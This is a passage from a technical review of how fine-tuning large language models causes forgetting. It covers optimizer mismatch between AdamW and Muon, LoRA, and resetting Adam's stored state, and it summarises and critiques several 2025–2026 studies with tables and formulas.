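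Chen and colleagues also plotted a learning-forgetting frontier, and MoFO did better on it than LoRA and two penalties on distance from the pretrained weights. The plot leaves out ordinary Adam at a range of lower learning rates, which is the easiest alternative and the comparison a practitioner would most want. On a sequence of eight tasks with TinyLlama-1.1B, MoFO reduced the average drop in scores on earlier tasks from 10.3 points to 5.4. Replay did better, with an average gain of 4.7 points on earlier tasks, and adding MoFO to replay increased that gain only to 4.8. MoFO adds about 4 to 5 percent to training time.

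NanoAdam, from *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025), updates only small weights. An image classifier that learned two tasks in turn kept its accuracy on the first task when trained with NanoAdam, but lost much of it with AdamW. MoFO should also barely change the output rows of absent tokens, since their first moments are far smaller than those of rows in use, but Chen and colleagues did not examine those rows separately.

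## Fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining

Optimizer mismatch means fine-tuning a model with a different kind of optimizer from the one used in pretraining. Most open models were pretrained with Adam or AdamW, which are also the usual choice for fine-tuning, but Muon is now an alternative at both stages. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open-weight models, were pretrained with Muon or a variant of it, and Muon's smaller optimizer state makes it attractive for fine-tuning models pretrained with Adam. Moonlight's developers, who also pretrained their model with Muon, reported in 2025 that mismatch hurts in both directions. Four papers from 2026 measure its effects. They track forgetting by loss on old text or by benchmark scores, and none of them tests refusals.

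### The matching optimizer usually forgets less

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2-small from scratch on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and one with Muon. They fine-tuned each version on three datasets, MetaMathQA (math problems), Alpaca (instructions) and Magicoder (programming tasks). Each run made about two passes through the data and used no weight decay. They tested AdamW and Muon on the same grid of four or five learning rates. The rates were comparable because this version of Muon scales its steps to about the size of AdamW's.

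In all six combinations of pretraining optimizer and dataset, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer gave the better learning-forgetting frontier, reaching the same loss on the new task with a lower loss on old text. Liu and colleagues present the frontiers as curves and give no single figure for the size of the advantage.

They repeated half of the test at a larger scale. On Llama-2-7B, a model pretrained with AdamW, one pass through MetaMathQA gave a better frontier with AdamW than with Muon. They had no suitable Muon-pretrained model of that size, so they couldn't test whether Muon would do better than AdamW on one.

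Qu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama 2-7B. The table shows the math score after fine-tuning on 100,000 math problems, and the average score on five commonsense tests, which measures retention. Each method used its best learning rate for math, and the scores are averaged over three runs.

| Fine-tuning method | Math score | Commonsense average |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 63.5 |
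| Full, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Full, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

Full fine-tuning with Muon improved math less than with Adam and still caused more forgetting, so the additional forgetting can't be explained by greater learning. A lower learning rate might have preserved some of Muon's commonsense score, but it probably would have lowered the math score further.

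The harm from an optimizer mismatch also depends on the new data. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on general instructions, full fine-tuning with Muon matched Adam (67.6 against 67.5 on commonsense tests). They also used cosine distance to measure how much the direction of the weights changed. Muon's change was 5.6 to 7.4 times as large as Adam's on math and code, but smaller than Adam's on the general instructions. It is not yet known why Muon moves the weights so far on some datasets.

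In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nanoGPT (124 million weights) and Pythia-70M on code, math, text about music, and chat. For each optimizer, they tried 11 learning rates and, among the runs that reached the same loss on the new data, kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out old text. Fine-tuning with Muon and its variants caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW on nanoGPT and 2.1 times as much on Pythia-70M.

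Those averages cover a wide range of results. On nanoGPT, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on the old data by 0.372 under Muon and 0.137 under AdamW, a ratio of 2.7. Fine-tuning on the music text raised it by nearly the same amount under both, 0.115 under Muon and 0.106 under AdamW.

The starting point of these runs is also unclear. Geetika and colleagues write that all of them began from one AdamW-pretrained model, yet they list a different starting loss for each optimizer. For Pythia-70M, the starting losses for AdamW, Muon and SGD are within 0.001 of the losses those optimizers reached in an earlier experiment that continued the model's pretraining for 1,400 steps. If the Muon runs began from the model Muon had trained in that experiment, the ratios don't describe a clean switch from AdamW to Muon.

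### SGD in small networks and in language models

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their GPT-2 models with SGD. These models learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more than models fine-tuned with the other optimizers at the same level of new learning. This appears to contradict the small-network experiments by Ashley and colleagues, in which plain SGD usually retained the most. No experiment has tested the two results against each other, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

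The most natural explanation is whether the fine-tuning optimizer matches the pretraining optimizer. Ashley and colleagues trained each network from random weights with one optimizer through every phase, so SGD always continued from weights that SGD had produced. In the GPT-2 experiments, SGD always took over from AdamW or Muon. This difference could explain why SGD did best in the first case and worst in the second. Testing this would require a language model pretrained with SGD, but SGD learns rare tokens so slowly that few people would want to train one.

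The two groups also used different rules under the same name. Ashley and colleagues recommended SGD without momentum. Liu and colleagues used momentum of 0.9 and rescaled the step for each weight matrix:

```
w ← w − η · 0.2 · √(mn) · b / ‖b‖
```

Here b is the momentum buffer for a matrix with m rows and n columns, and ‖b‖ is its length. The typical weight in every matrix moves by 0.2η per step, however small the gradients are. Plain SGD barely changes layers with tiny gradients, but the rescaled version does not spare them, although the steps within a matrix remain proportional to the momentum. Liu and colleagues also don't list the learning rates they tried for SGD, and a grid without low rates would make SGD's frontier look worse than it is.

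By contrast, Geetika and colleagues found that SGD raised the old loss less than AdamW did, by 0.125 against 0.162 on nanoGPT and by 0.152 against 0.283 on Pythia-70M. They set these SGD runs aside because SGD started from a clearly higher loss. Even so, at the same loss on new data, SGD's final losses on old text were close to AdamW's (3.310 against 3.304 on nanoGPT, and 3.783 against 3.811 on Pythia-70M). Their fine-tuning lasted only 64 steps, while the GPT-2 runs lasted between 800 and 6,100. The claim that SGD is bad for retention in language models therefore rests mostly on one paper and on a modified form of SGD.

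### Optimizers as different measures of step size

To explain why it could matter which optimizer trained a model, Liu and colleagues start from a common description of optimizers. In this description, each optimizer takes the step that would lower the loss the most among all steps of a limited size, and optimizers differ in how they measure size.

If the size of an update is measured by its largest entry, the best step of a given size moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction opposite to its gradient. This is sign descent, which Adam roughly follows. If size is instead measured by the largest singular value, which is the most the update can stretch any input, the best step is equally strong in all singular directions. This is Muon without momentum.

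Both measures belong to one family of norms:

```
‖A‖(α,β) = the largest value of ‖Ax‖β / ‖x‖α over all inputs x
```

The subscripts denote the norms used to measure the vectors. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the 2-norm is ordinary length, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute value. Sign descent corresponds to α = 1 and β = ∞, and Muon to α = β = 2.

Liu and colleagues argue that the choice of optimizer affects a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They say an optimizer built on α = 1 tends to keep the 1-norm of a layer's inputs small. Statisticians have long used 1-norm penalties to push most entries of a vector toward zero, so AdamW should produce sparse inputs, with a few large numbers and many small ones, while Muon should produce denser ones. As predicted, activations in their GPT-2 models were sparser after AdamW than after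 Muon, especially the inputs.

They also trained models with two less common optimizers, labeled (1,1) and (∞,∞) after their norms, and the results appear to support the same pattern. However, their appendix swaps the formulas for these two norms relative to their own definition. If the code follows the appendix, the labels on those runs are swapped too, and the results count against the pattern.

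The next step connects activations to forgetting. Starting from the curvature formula F ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ, Liu and colleagues make a series of approximations for a single layer and arrive at

```
F ∝ ½ · average of ‖ΔW x‖²
```

where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and x is the layer's input when the model reads old text. In this approximation, forgetting is the amount by which fine-tuning changes the layer's outputs on old text.

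Equal-sized weight changes like Adam's are much safer when old inputs are sparse. Suppose that fine-tuning raises every weight in one row of a layer with 1,024 inputs by the same amount a. If an old input has length 1 and only one nonzero number, the output changes by a. If an input of the same length is spread evenly, with each number equal to 1/32, the output changes by 32a. Muon limits the change in output for every input of a given length, sparse or dense. In an AdamW-pretrained model, part of that protection would be wasted on dense inputs that seldom occur, and would prevent some new learning.

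### The theorem and its four assumptions

Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem, which needs four assumptions:

1. Forgetting follows the layer formula above. This ignores the slope of the old loss, interactions between layers, and differences in how much each output matters.
2. The fine-tuning update changes the outputs on old text about as much as its norm allows, up to a constant factor. This is a strong assumption, because the update comes from new data and need not line up with old inputs.
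3. The new loss falls in a straight line as the weights move. That is reasonable for a small change and doubtful for a long run at a high learning rate.
4. The pretraining optimizer determines the shape of the activations, and the fine-tuning optimizer determines the shape of the changes it causes in a layer's outputs. This is probably the strongest of the four. For AdamW it requires that the absolute values of a layer's inputs add up to no more than a fixed multiple of the largest one, however wide the layer is. Real AdamW activations are sparser than Muon's, but the measurements don't show anything that extreme. Liu and colleagues concede that the assumption "may be slightly strong".

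Under these assumptions, an optimizer with the same α as the pretraining optimizer and a β of at least 2 keeps forgetting within a constant factor of the lowest achievable by any optimizer with β between 1 and 2, at the same level of new learning.

The theorem covers only one direction of the mismatch that the experiments found. It compares Adam with Muon for an AdamW-pretrained model, since Muon's β of 2 is within the range, but not for a Muon-pretrained model, since Adam's β is infinite. Because its constant is unspecified, the theorem also can't rank two optimizers whose results are close. It doesn't cover SGD, because SGD measures a step by the ordinary length of the whole list of weight changes, which is not a norm in this family.

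The theorem also implies that optimizers similar to the one used in pretraining should do well. Liu and colleagues suggest sign descent or Lion as alternatives for fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW, although Lion caused more forgetting than Adam in the single-rate comparison by Chen and colleagues.

### Two optimizers, two solutions to the same problem

Qu and colleagues use a smaller mathematical example to show that optimizers can settle on different weights even when both fit the data perfectly. The task is to find a matrix W for which Wx = y, given one input x and one target y. Many matrices satisfy this. They start from W = 0, use sign descent in place of Adam, leave out momentum, and let the step size shrink toward zero slowly enough for training to finish. They prove that the two rules end at

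```
Sign descent:  W = y · sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁
Muon:          W = y · xᵀ / ‖x‖₂²
```

Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, finds the solution whose largest entry is as small as possible. Muon finds the one whose largest singular value is as small as possible. With x = (3, 1) and y = 1, sign descent ends at W = (0.25, 0.25) and Muon at W = (0.3, 0.1), and both fit y exactly. SGD would also end at (0.3, 0.1), so this example distinguishes Adam from the other two but not Muon from SGD.

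Their real models also differ in stable rank, as the GPT-2 models do. But the toy problem doesn't reproduce mismatch, as extending the example shows. Suppose the model must now fit a second input, z = (1, 2), and its current answer is r below the target. Sign descent adds r(1/3, 1/3) to the weights, which changes the answer for the old input by 4r/3. Muon adds r(0.2, 0.4), which changes the old answer by r. The size of r depends on the starting weights but is the same for both fine-tuning rules, so Muon does less damage here whichever optimizer trained the starting weights. With other inputs, sign descent would do less damage in both cases. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no theory of how mismatch disrupts old knowledge.

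### What LoRA does to the gap

Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, to study both directions of mismatch. They tuned the Adam run until the two models had similar scores on language benchmarks (0.21 for Muon and 0.19 for Adam). They then fine-tuned both on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA. The table gives perplexity on held-out articles, averaged over three runs at the best learning rate for each method. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

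| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 14.38 | 15.13 |
| Full, Adam | 14.84 | 14.95 |
| LoRA, Muon | 14.44 | 15.23 |
| LoRA, Adam | 14.72 | 15.18 |

The matching optimizer gives lower perplexity in every comparison, but these figures measure only how well the models learned the new text, not what they forgot.

On the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA shrinks the gap between the two optimizers from 0.46 to 0.28, or by 39 percent. On the Adam-pretrained model, it shrinks the gap from 0.18 to 0.05. Qu and colleagues report the second reduction as 78 percent, based on perplexity relative to the pretrained model. The rounded values in the table give 72 percent, since the differences are small enough for rounding to affect the percentage.

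The gap also shrinks for different reasons in the two models. On the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA lowers the perplexity of the mismatched optimizer, Adam, from 14.84 to 14.72. On the Adam-pretrained model, LoRA raises perplexity with both optimizers, but more with Adam than with Muon, and both LoRA results are worse than full fine-tuning with Muon, the mismatched optimizer.

Better evidence that LoRA helps comes from standard benchmarks. Across 14 language and vision tasks, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA reduced Adam's lead over Muon by an average of 0.72 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.04). These scores, too, measure performance on the new tasks. The evidence on retention comes from the Llama 2-7B experiment, where LoRA with Muon beat full fine-tuning with Muon on both math and commonsense. Muon's deficit in commonsense score was 1.4 points with full fine-tuning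 and 0.8 with LoRA.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's limits on the update, which leave a mismatched optimizer less room to do damage. If they are right, the benefit should shrink as the rank rises and LoRA becomes more like full fine-tuning. This happened on the math data, where Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks but fell behind at high ranks. Forgetting varied less regularly with rank. At a fixed learning rate, Muon forgot more than Adam at low ranks and nearly the same amount at ranks 32 to 64. Above those ranks, Muon's forgetting grew faster than Adam's.

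This result need not conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that full fine-tuning beats LoRA when the comparison includes lower learning rates. Liu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by the matching optimizer, while Qu and colleagues asked whether LoRA makes a mismatched optimizer less harmful.

The two papers agree where they overlap. In the perplexity table, full fine-tuning with the matching optimizer has the best result in both columns. In the Llama table, LoRA with Adam learned less math than full fine-tuning with Adam but forgot less. Liu and colleagues found the same when they ran each method only at its best learning rate for math.

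On this evidence, someone who can use the pretraining optimizer and tune the learning rate has little reason to choose LoRA for retention. LoRA is more useful to someone who has to fine-tune with a different optimizer. The effect of rank also seems to depend on whether the optimizers match. With a matching optimizer, higher ranks gave Liu and colleagues a better frontier, while very high ranks hurt Muon on an Adam-pretrained model. Nobody has traced complete frontiers for LoRA with mismatched optimizers.

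### Pretraining data and the choice between AdamW and Muon

When both stages use the same optimizer, the better choice may depend on the fine-tuning task. Liu and colleagues compared AdamW throughout with Muon throughout. Before fine-tuning, the Muon-pretrained GPT-2 had lower loss on everything, including old text (2.974 against 3.010) and math (3.200 against 3.510). After fine-tuning, Muon's frontier was clearly better on instructions and slightly better on code, but slightly worse on math.

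They suspect that models trained with Muon memorize examples before learning the patterns in them. To test this, they trained models on 40 million tokens of text, shuffling the words in about half the passages so that a model could learn those passages only by rote. They then tested whether the models could reproduce the next eight tokens of a passage from the training data. On shuffled text, models trained with Muon succeeded 12.2 percent of the time and those trained with AdamW 7.0 percent. On normal text, the AdamW models did better, with 49.8 percent against 44.8 percent. Models trained with Muon do seem to memorize more readily, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused Muon's weaker results on math.

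*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that the amount of pretraining data matters. It includes nearly 600 pretraining runs on models of 30 to 600 million weights, using between 150 million and 154 billion tokens, and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on instructions, two math datasets and text about music. Li, Gai and colleagues fine-tuned the AdamW-pretrained models with AdamW and the Muon-pretrained models with both optimizers, and used the best results to build each frontier.

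Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every model size and amount of data. It also had the better frontier after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW overtook it with more. The table shows the smallest amount of pretraining data, in tokens per weight, at which AdamW was ahead.

| Model size | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (math) | StackMathQA (math) | MusicPile (music) |
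|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 160 | 80 | 320 | 640 |
| 60M | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100M | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 300M | 40 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 600M | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. At 600 million weights, AdamW was ahead on all four datasets by that point. The crossovers are approximate because Li and colleagues doubled the data from one setting to the next. Nobody has tested whether the crossovers keep falling in models above 600 million weights.

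The GPT-2 results fit this pattern surprisingly well. Liu and colleagues used about 65 tokens per weight for models of 123 million weights. At 100 million weights, the crossover is at 80 tokens per weight for Alpaca, where their Muon model was still ahead, and 40 for math, where it had fallen slightly behind. This could be a coincidence, because the data and training recipes differed.

The reversal also occurred when Li and colleagues tried to limit forgetting. They repeated the 60-million-weight comparison with 10 to 30 percent replay, and separately with a penalty on changing weights that matter for old text. Both methods reduced forgetting and could delay the crossover from 80 to 320 tokens per weight. AdamW still did better at large amounts of data, except in one case with the penalty, where Muon regained the lead at the largest amount.

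### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how easily a disturbance can change a model's predictions. Their margin-to-spread ratio compares the correct token's logit (its score before the softmax function) with all the others:

```
ratio = (correct logit − mean of the other logits) / (standard deviation of the other logits)
```

Suppose one model puts the correct logit 8 above the mean of the others, which have a standard deviation of 2, so its ratio of margin to standard deviation is 4. Another model puts the correct logit 10 above the mean, but the others have a standard deviation of 4, so its ratio is only 2.5. The second model has the larger margin, but its incorrect logits are more spread out, and some may be close to the correct one.

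Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fraction of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one after random noise is added to every logit. If the noise is as large as each model's own spread, the bound is 84 percent for the first model and 68 percent for the second. However, a single wrong token can change the model's top choice, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. Li and colleagues note that the bound is of little use for judging that risk unless the squared ratio is much larger than the number of wrong tokens.

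In the language models, Muon had the higher ratio with little pretraining data and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot, a pattern similar to that of the frontiers. Across 72 models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how much random noise could be added to a model's weights before its loss rose by 0.05.

The match is imperfect because AdamW-pretrained models tolerated more weight noise than Muon-pretrained ones at every size and every amount of data, even the small amounts at which Muon had the higher ratio. They typically tolerated about 1.4 times as much. Muon's early lead after fine-tuning may therefore owe more to its lower starting loss than to more robust predictions.

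Their theorem is further from the experiments. It concerns a single matrix that stores random facts, after one training step from zero, and it compares Muon with gradient descent rather than AdamW. As the number of facts per dimension grows, the ratio for gradient descent rises to about 1.18 times the ratio for Muon. When Li and colleagues substituted sign descent, which is AdamW's first step, the ratio never exceeded Muon's and was only 0.93 times as large at the largest number of facts they tried.

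### Which direction of mismatch matters

The reversal concerns which optimizer to pretrain with, so it doesn't overturn the rule that fine-tuning should use the same optimizer as pretraining. Li and colleagues tested that rule directly on models of 60 million weights, using GSM8K. For models pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with AdamW gave the better frontier at every amount of pretraining data. For models pretrained with Muon, the AdamW and Muon frontiers were close, and neither was consistently better.

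This agrees with the other experiments for AdamW-pretrained models, which include most open models. For Muon-pretrained models, it conflicts with the GPT-2 experiments, where Muon did better on all three datasets, and with Muon's lower perplexity on the 561-million-weight model. The studies differ in model size and fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues also used weight decay during fine-tuning and tried AdamW learning rates up to 0.01, at least ten times the highest rate in the GPT-2 experiments. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the disagreement.

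Switching optimizers for fine-tuning also did not keep the Muon-pretrained models ahead at higher token counts. At 20 tokens per weight, they had better frontiers than the AdamW-pretrained model with either fine-tuning optimizer. From 320 tokens per weight onward, using AdamW in both stages gave a better frontier than pretraining with Muon and fine-tuning with either optimizer.

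## Carrying over, resetting or losing the optimizer's stored state

When a new training stage begins, a developer who saved a full checkpoint can load the optimizer's stored state, which for Adam is two moments and a step count, and continue as if training had never stopped. They can also reset the state to zero, which happens by default when a fine-tuning program creates a new optimizer. Someone who downloads a released model usually gets only the weights, so their optimizer has to start from zero. This forced reset affects the weights in the same way as a chosen one, but the person who downloaded the model can't check whether keeping the state would have been better.

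### How long old gradients last

At every step, Adam multiplies each stored average by its decay factor β and adds a share of the new gradient (or of its square). After n steps, a fraction βⁿ of the old average remains. Its half-life, the number of steps until half remains, is

```
half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(β)
```

| Decay factor β | Half-life in steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
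|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ % |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.6% | 5 × 10⁻²¹ % |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.0043% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |

The first moment usually has a decay factor of 0.9, so it loses nearly all trace of the previous stage within a few dozen steps. The second moment's decay factor varies more. At 0.95, a common value in language model pretraining, almost nothing inherited remains after 100 steps. At 0.999, the value Kingma and Ba suggested, much of the inherited second moment can remain at the end of a fine-tuning run of several hundred steps.

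An inherited second moment affects how far weights move, because Adam divides by its square root. Suppose a weight's gradients are ten times as large on the new data as they were late in pretraining and keep the same sign, and the inherited first moment is about zero. With β₂ = 0.999, the weight's steps grow to about five times the learning rate by step 18, because the first moment adjusts to the new gradients much faster than the second. With β₂ = 0.95, they peak at about 1.1 times the learning rate. After a full reset, they would equal the learning rate throughout.

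If the new gradients are a tenth as large as the old ones, an inherited second moment with β₂ = 0.999 keeps updates at 10 to 14 percent of the learning rate for the first 700 steps. A run that keeps this state might forget less than one that resets it simply because its weights move less. Comparisons of kept and reset state, like comparisons of optimizers, therefore need to use runs that have learned the new data equally well.

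### The first step after a reset

After a full reset, Adam's next step is like the first step of training. Because Adam corrects for moments that start at zero, every weight whose gradient magnitude is well above ε moves by about the full learning rate η, in a direction that depends on a single batch.

Later in a run, most weights move less per step than they do in the first step after a reset, because gradients from different batches partly cancel in the first moment. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard estimate of the typical step, √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) times the learning rate η, or about 0.23η for β₁ = 0.9. The estimate treats gradients as pure noise. On that assumption, the first step after a reset is more than four times as long as an ordinary one. By the curvature formula F ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ, it does 19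 times as much damage as an ordinary step in the same direction. The typical step then shrinks quickly, to 0.71η at step 2, 0.33η at step 10 and 0.26η at step 20.

Warmup keeps these early steps short by raising the learning rate from near zero. With a linear warmup of 1,000 steps, the learning rate is 0.1 percent of its maximum at step 1 and 2 percent at step 20. By then, the first moment averages over enough batches to give a more reliable direction. Running a few dozen batches with the learning rate at zero also avoids the oversized first step, because it fills the moments without moving the weights. Those averages describe the new data, so this doesn't recover anything from pretraining.

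Resetting only part of Adam's state can make the first updates smaller or larger than usual. If a program clears the first moment but keeps the second moment and a large step count, Adam no longer corrects for the empty average. With β₁ = 0.9, the first moment is then a tenth of the new gradient, so a weight with a steady gradient moves a tenth as far as usual. Its updates take about seven steps to return to half their usual size. If a program instead restores both moments but restarts the step count, Adam applies the correction to averages that don't need it. This multiplies the first step by about 2.2 with β₂ = 0.95, and by about 0.3 with β₂ = 0.999. A description of a run with an optimizer state reset is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parts were reset.

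Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested warmup after a full reset. They pretrained a model of 405 million weights with AdamW on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English corpus. They then reset the state and continued on either a newer English corpus or German web text, with warmup lasting 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 percent of the planned run. Without warmup, the validation loss spiked early and the model forgot fastest. After 50 billion tokens, all four warmup lengths gave similar losses on both old and new data.

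Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the spike to the high initial learning rate combined with noisy gradients and the reset. They did not repeat the test with the optimizer state kept, so the reset's share of the spike is unknown. The recovery also took place within a very long run. At their batch size, 50 billion tokens is about 22,000 steps, while many fine-tuning runs last a few hundred, so a short run could end before the early damage fades.

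### Keeping or dropping the state over 40 billion tokens

Starting from the same 405-million-weight model, Ibrahim and colleagues also compared training on 40 billion tokens of the newer English corpus with and without AdamW's pretraining state. Both runs used the same schedule, which warmed the learning rate up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then began to decay it slowly. The validation losses differed slightly at first but were similar by the end, and Ibrahim and colleagues attributed the remaining difference to randomness.

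They explain the result by how quickly the old moments decay, stating that less than 0.0044 percent of the moment estimates after 1,000 steps comes from pretraining. That figure fits a decay factor of 0.99 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.0043 percent), but they report using 0.9 and 0.95. With 0.95, the share is about 5 × 10⁻²¹ percent, and with 0.9 it is smaller still, so the argument is stronger for their own model than it appears from their figure. The argument does not apply to a second moment with a decay factor of 0.999, which keeps 37 percent of its old value after 1,000 steps.

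The learning-rate schedule also made any effect from dropping the state unlikely. At a constant learning rate, an inherited first moment can move a weight by at most about nine full steps, because its contributions shrink as 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. When the learning rate rises linearly over about 1,320 steps, as it did here, the total is only about 7 percent of one full step, because the old first moment has almost disappeared before the learning rate is high enough for it to matter. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can drop AdamW's state before a long run with warmup and a β₂ of 0.95. It is much weaker evidence about a short fine-tuning run that starts at its full learning rate with a β₂ of 0.999.

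Ibrahim and colleagues reset the optimizer state in all their main experiments because open models rarely come with it. Their results on larger models, of about 10 billion weights, show that continued training can work well after a reset, but not whether keeping the state would have worked better. The section on low-precision training describes a rounding experiment that also compares retained and reset state.

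### Changing the optimizer between stages in larger models

Zhao and colleagues tested larger models, but they varied the optimizer itself, not whether its state was kept. They pretrained models of 1.2 billion weights on about 24 billion tokens, choosing at random at each step between an AdamW and a Muon update. The share of Muon updates ranged from zero to 100 percent across seven settings. They then fine-tuned each model on a broad mix of instructions at each of the same seven settings, with three runs for each of the 49 combinations.

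To separate the effect of using the same optimizer in pretraining and fine-tuning from the general quality of each optimizer, the researchers predicted each score from the averages for its pretraining and fine-tuning settings, then compared the prediction with the actual score. On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math and code, matching the optimizers made little difference. Using AdamW in both stages scored 0.2 points below the prediction, and Muon in both scored 0.2 points above it. The choice of fine-tuning optimizer alone shifted the average by between −0.9 and +0.7 points, with more Muon giving better scores.

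Forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining data, was smaller when the two stages used similar shares of Muon. This agrees with the GPT-2 results of Liu and colleagues, at about ten times the model size. However, Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting at only one learning rate, so they did not trace a learning-forgetting frontier. When they continued training on the pretraining data itself in another experiment, the advantage of a matching optimizer disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination. Switching optimizers can therefore appear harmful when the learning rate suits only one of them, and a comparison of kept and reset state could mislead in the same way.

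Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned six AdamW-pretrained open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Muon had the higher benchmark average on five of the six, though the differences were small except on Llama-2-7B. These scores measure final ability after broad instruction training, which covers many of the abilities tested, so they don't conflict with the larger losses that Qu and colleagues found on commonsense tests after training only on math.

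### Confusion and lost answer mass

In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) measured step by step which stored gradients helped or hurt, which final losses can't show. They used three small models, Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B. Each model first learned to classify the sentiment of short texts for 600 steps, then to classify news by topic for 128 steps, with single-token answers in both tasks. Training used Adam (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99) without weight decay and carried the full optimizer state from the first task to the second. Each model was trained with three random seeds on each of two versions of the news task, one that reused the sentiment task's answer tokens and one that used different tokens, for a total of 18 runs.

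Ruscio and colleagues split the loss on the old task into two parts:

```
−log p(correct answer) = −log p(correct answer, given that the model picks an old answer)
                         −log p(any old answer)
```

The first part, called confusion, is high when the model mixes up the old answers. The second part is high when the model has lost answer mass, meaning it has moved probability from the old answers to other tokens.

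Suppose that a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 on a positive review and "negative" 0.2, and spreads the other 0.2 over the rest of its vocabulary. After further training, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.02 and 0.8. "Positive" is now nine times as likely as "negative", up from three times, so the loss from confusing the two has fallen from 0.29 to 0.11. But the loss from missing answer mass has risen from 0.22 to 1.61, so the total loss has risen from 0.51 to 1.71.

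Most of the actual runs followed this pattern. The old answers lost probability in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. In two SmolLM2 runs, confusion fell so much that the total loss on the old task improved even though the old answers lost probability. A simple accuracy test can be misleading here. In the three Pythia runs with different answer tokens, accuracy on the old task fell from between 84 and 88 percent to zero, because some other token always had a higher probability than the correct answer. Yet the models kept much of the skill, since they were still right 63, 78 and 81 percent of the time when the choice was limited to the two old answers.

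### Which stored gradients do the harm

Each Adam step has a history part, which comes from the stored first moment, and a current part, which comes from the new batch's gradient. The same second moment scales both. Ruscio and colleagues multiplied each part by the slope of the answer-mass loss to estimate how much it raised or lowered that loss. They added up these estimates over all 1,664 steps of 13 runs.

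In all 13 runs, the history part increased the loss of answer mass and the current part reduced it. The history part was then split by the age of its gradients. The table shows one run for each model, and in each of these runs the two tasks had different answer tokens.

| Contribution to the rise in answer-mass loss | Pythia-410M | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moment inherited from the old task | +0.02 | +0.00 | +0.13 |
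| New-task gradients 1–4 steps old | −0.65 | +0.03 | −3.37 |
| New-task gradients 5–16 steps old | +3.38 | +1.18 | +12.29 |
| New-task gradients 17 or more steps old | +1.84 | +0.64 | +2.14 |
| Current gradient | −0.68 | −0.20 | −2.71 |
| Not explained by the estimate | +0.62 | +0.21 | +2.06 |
| Actual rise | +4.54 | +1.88 | +10.54 |

New-task gradients at least five steps old did harm in every run, while those from the last four steps helped in 12 of the 13 runs. The state inherited from the old task contributed little, partly because with β₁ = 0.9 the inherited first moment makes up only about 8 percent of the history part's total weight over 128 steps. Its measured share of the history part's net effect was even smaller, below 7 percent in every run and usually below 2 percent.

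A gradient can help when it is new and do harm ten steps later. Overshoot is a plausible explanation, though the measurements don't establish it. The model would move toward the new answers and go too far, and the next gradients would point back. The stored gradients would keep pushing the original way until enough new ones accumulated to cancel them. In a separate set of runs, rises in the old loss tended to persist from one step to the next under optimizers with momentum, and to alternate with falls under those without it. Ruscio and colleagues caution that the age groups also differ in size and weight, so the table does not prove that staleness is the cause.

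The estimates assume that the loss changes linearly during each step, which is sometimes untrue. In one Pythia run, the history and current parts add up to a fall of 0.46, but the answer-mass loss rose by 0.14, so the unexplained remainder was larger than the actual change.

### What happened when the history was cleared

To test whether stored gradients cause forgetting, Ruscio and colleagues cleared the first moment in new runs, at steps 8, 32 and 64 of the new task. They kept the second moment and the step count. In the main comparison, they also lengthened the first step after the reset to match the step Adam would otherwise have taken. The reset alone would have shortened that step, and any benefit might have come from the smaller step. Each copy then trained for 32 more steps.

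Clearing the optimizer's history did not always help right away. In one SmolLM2 run, the next step raised the old-task loss by 0.080 with the history kept and lowered it by 0.036 with the history cleared. In another, the loss fell by 0.038 with the history kept and by only 0.012 with it cleared.

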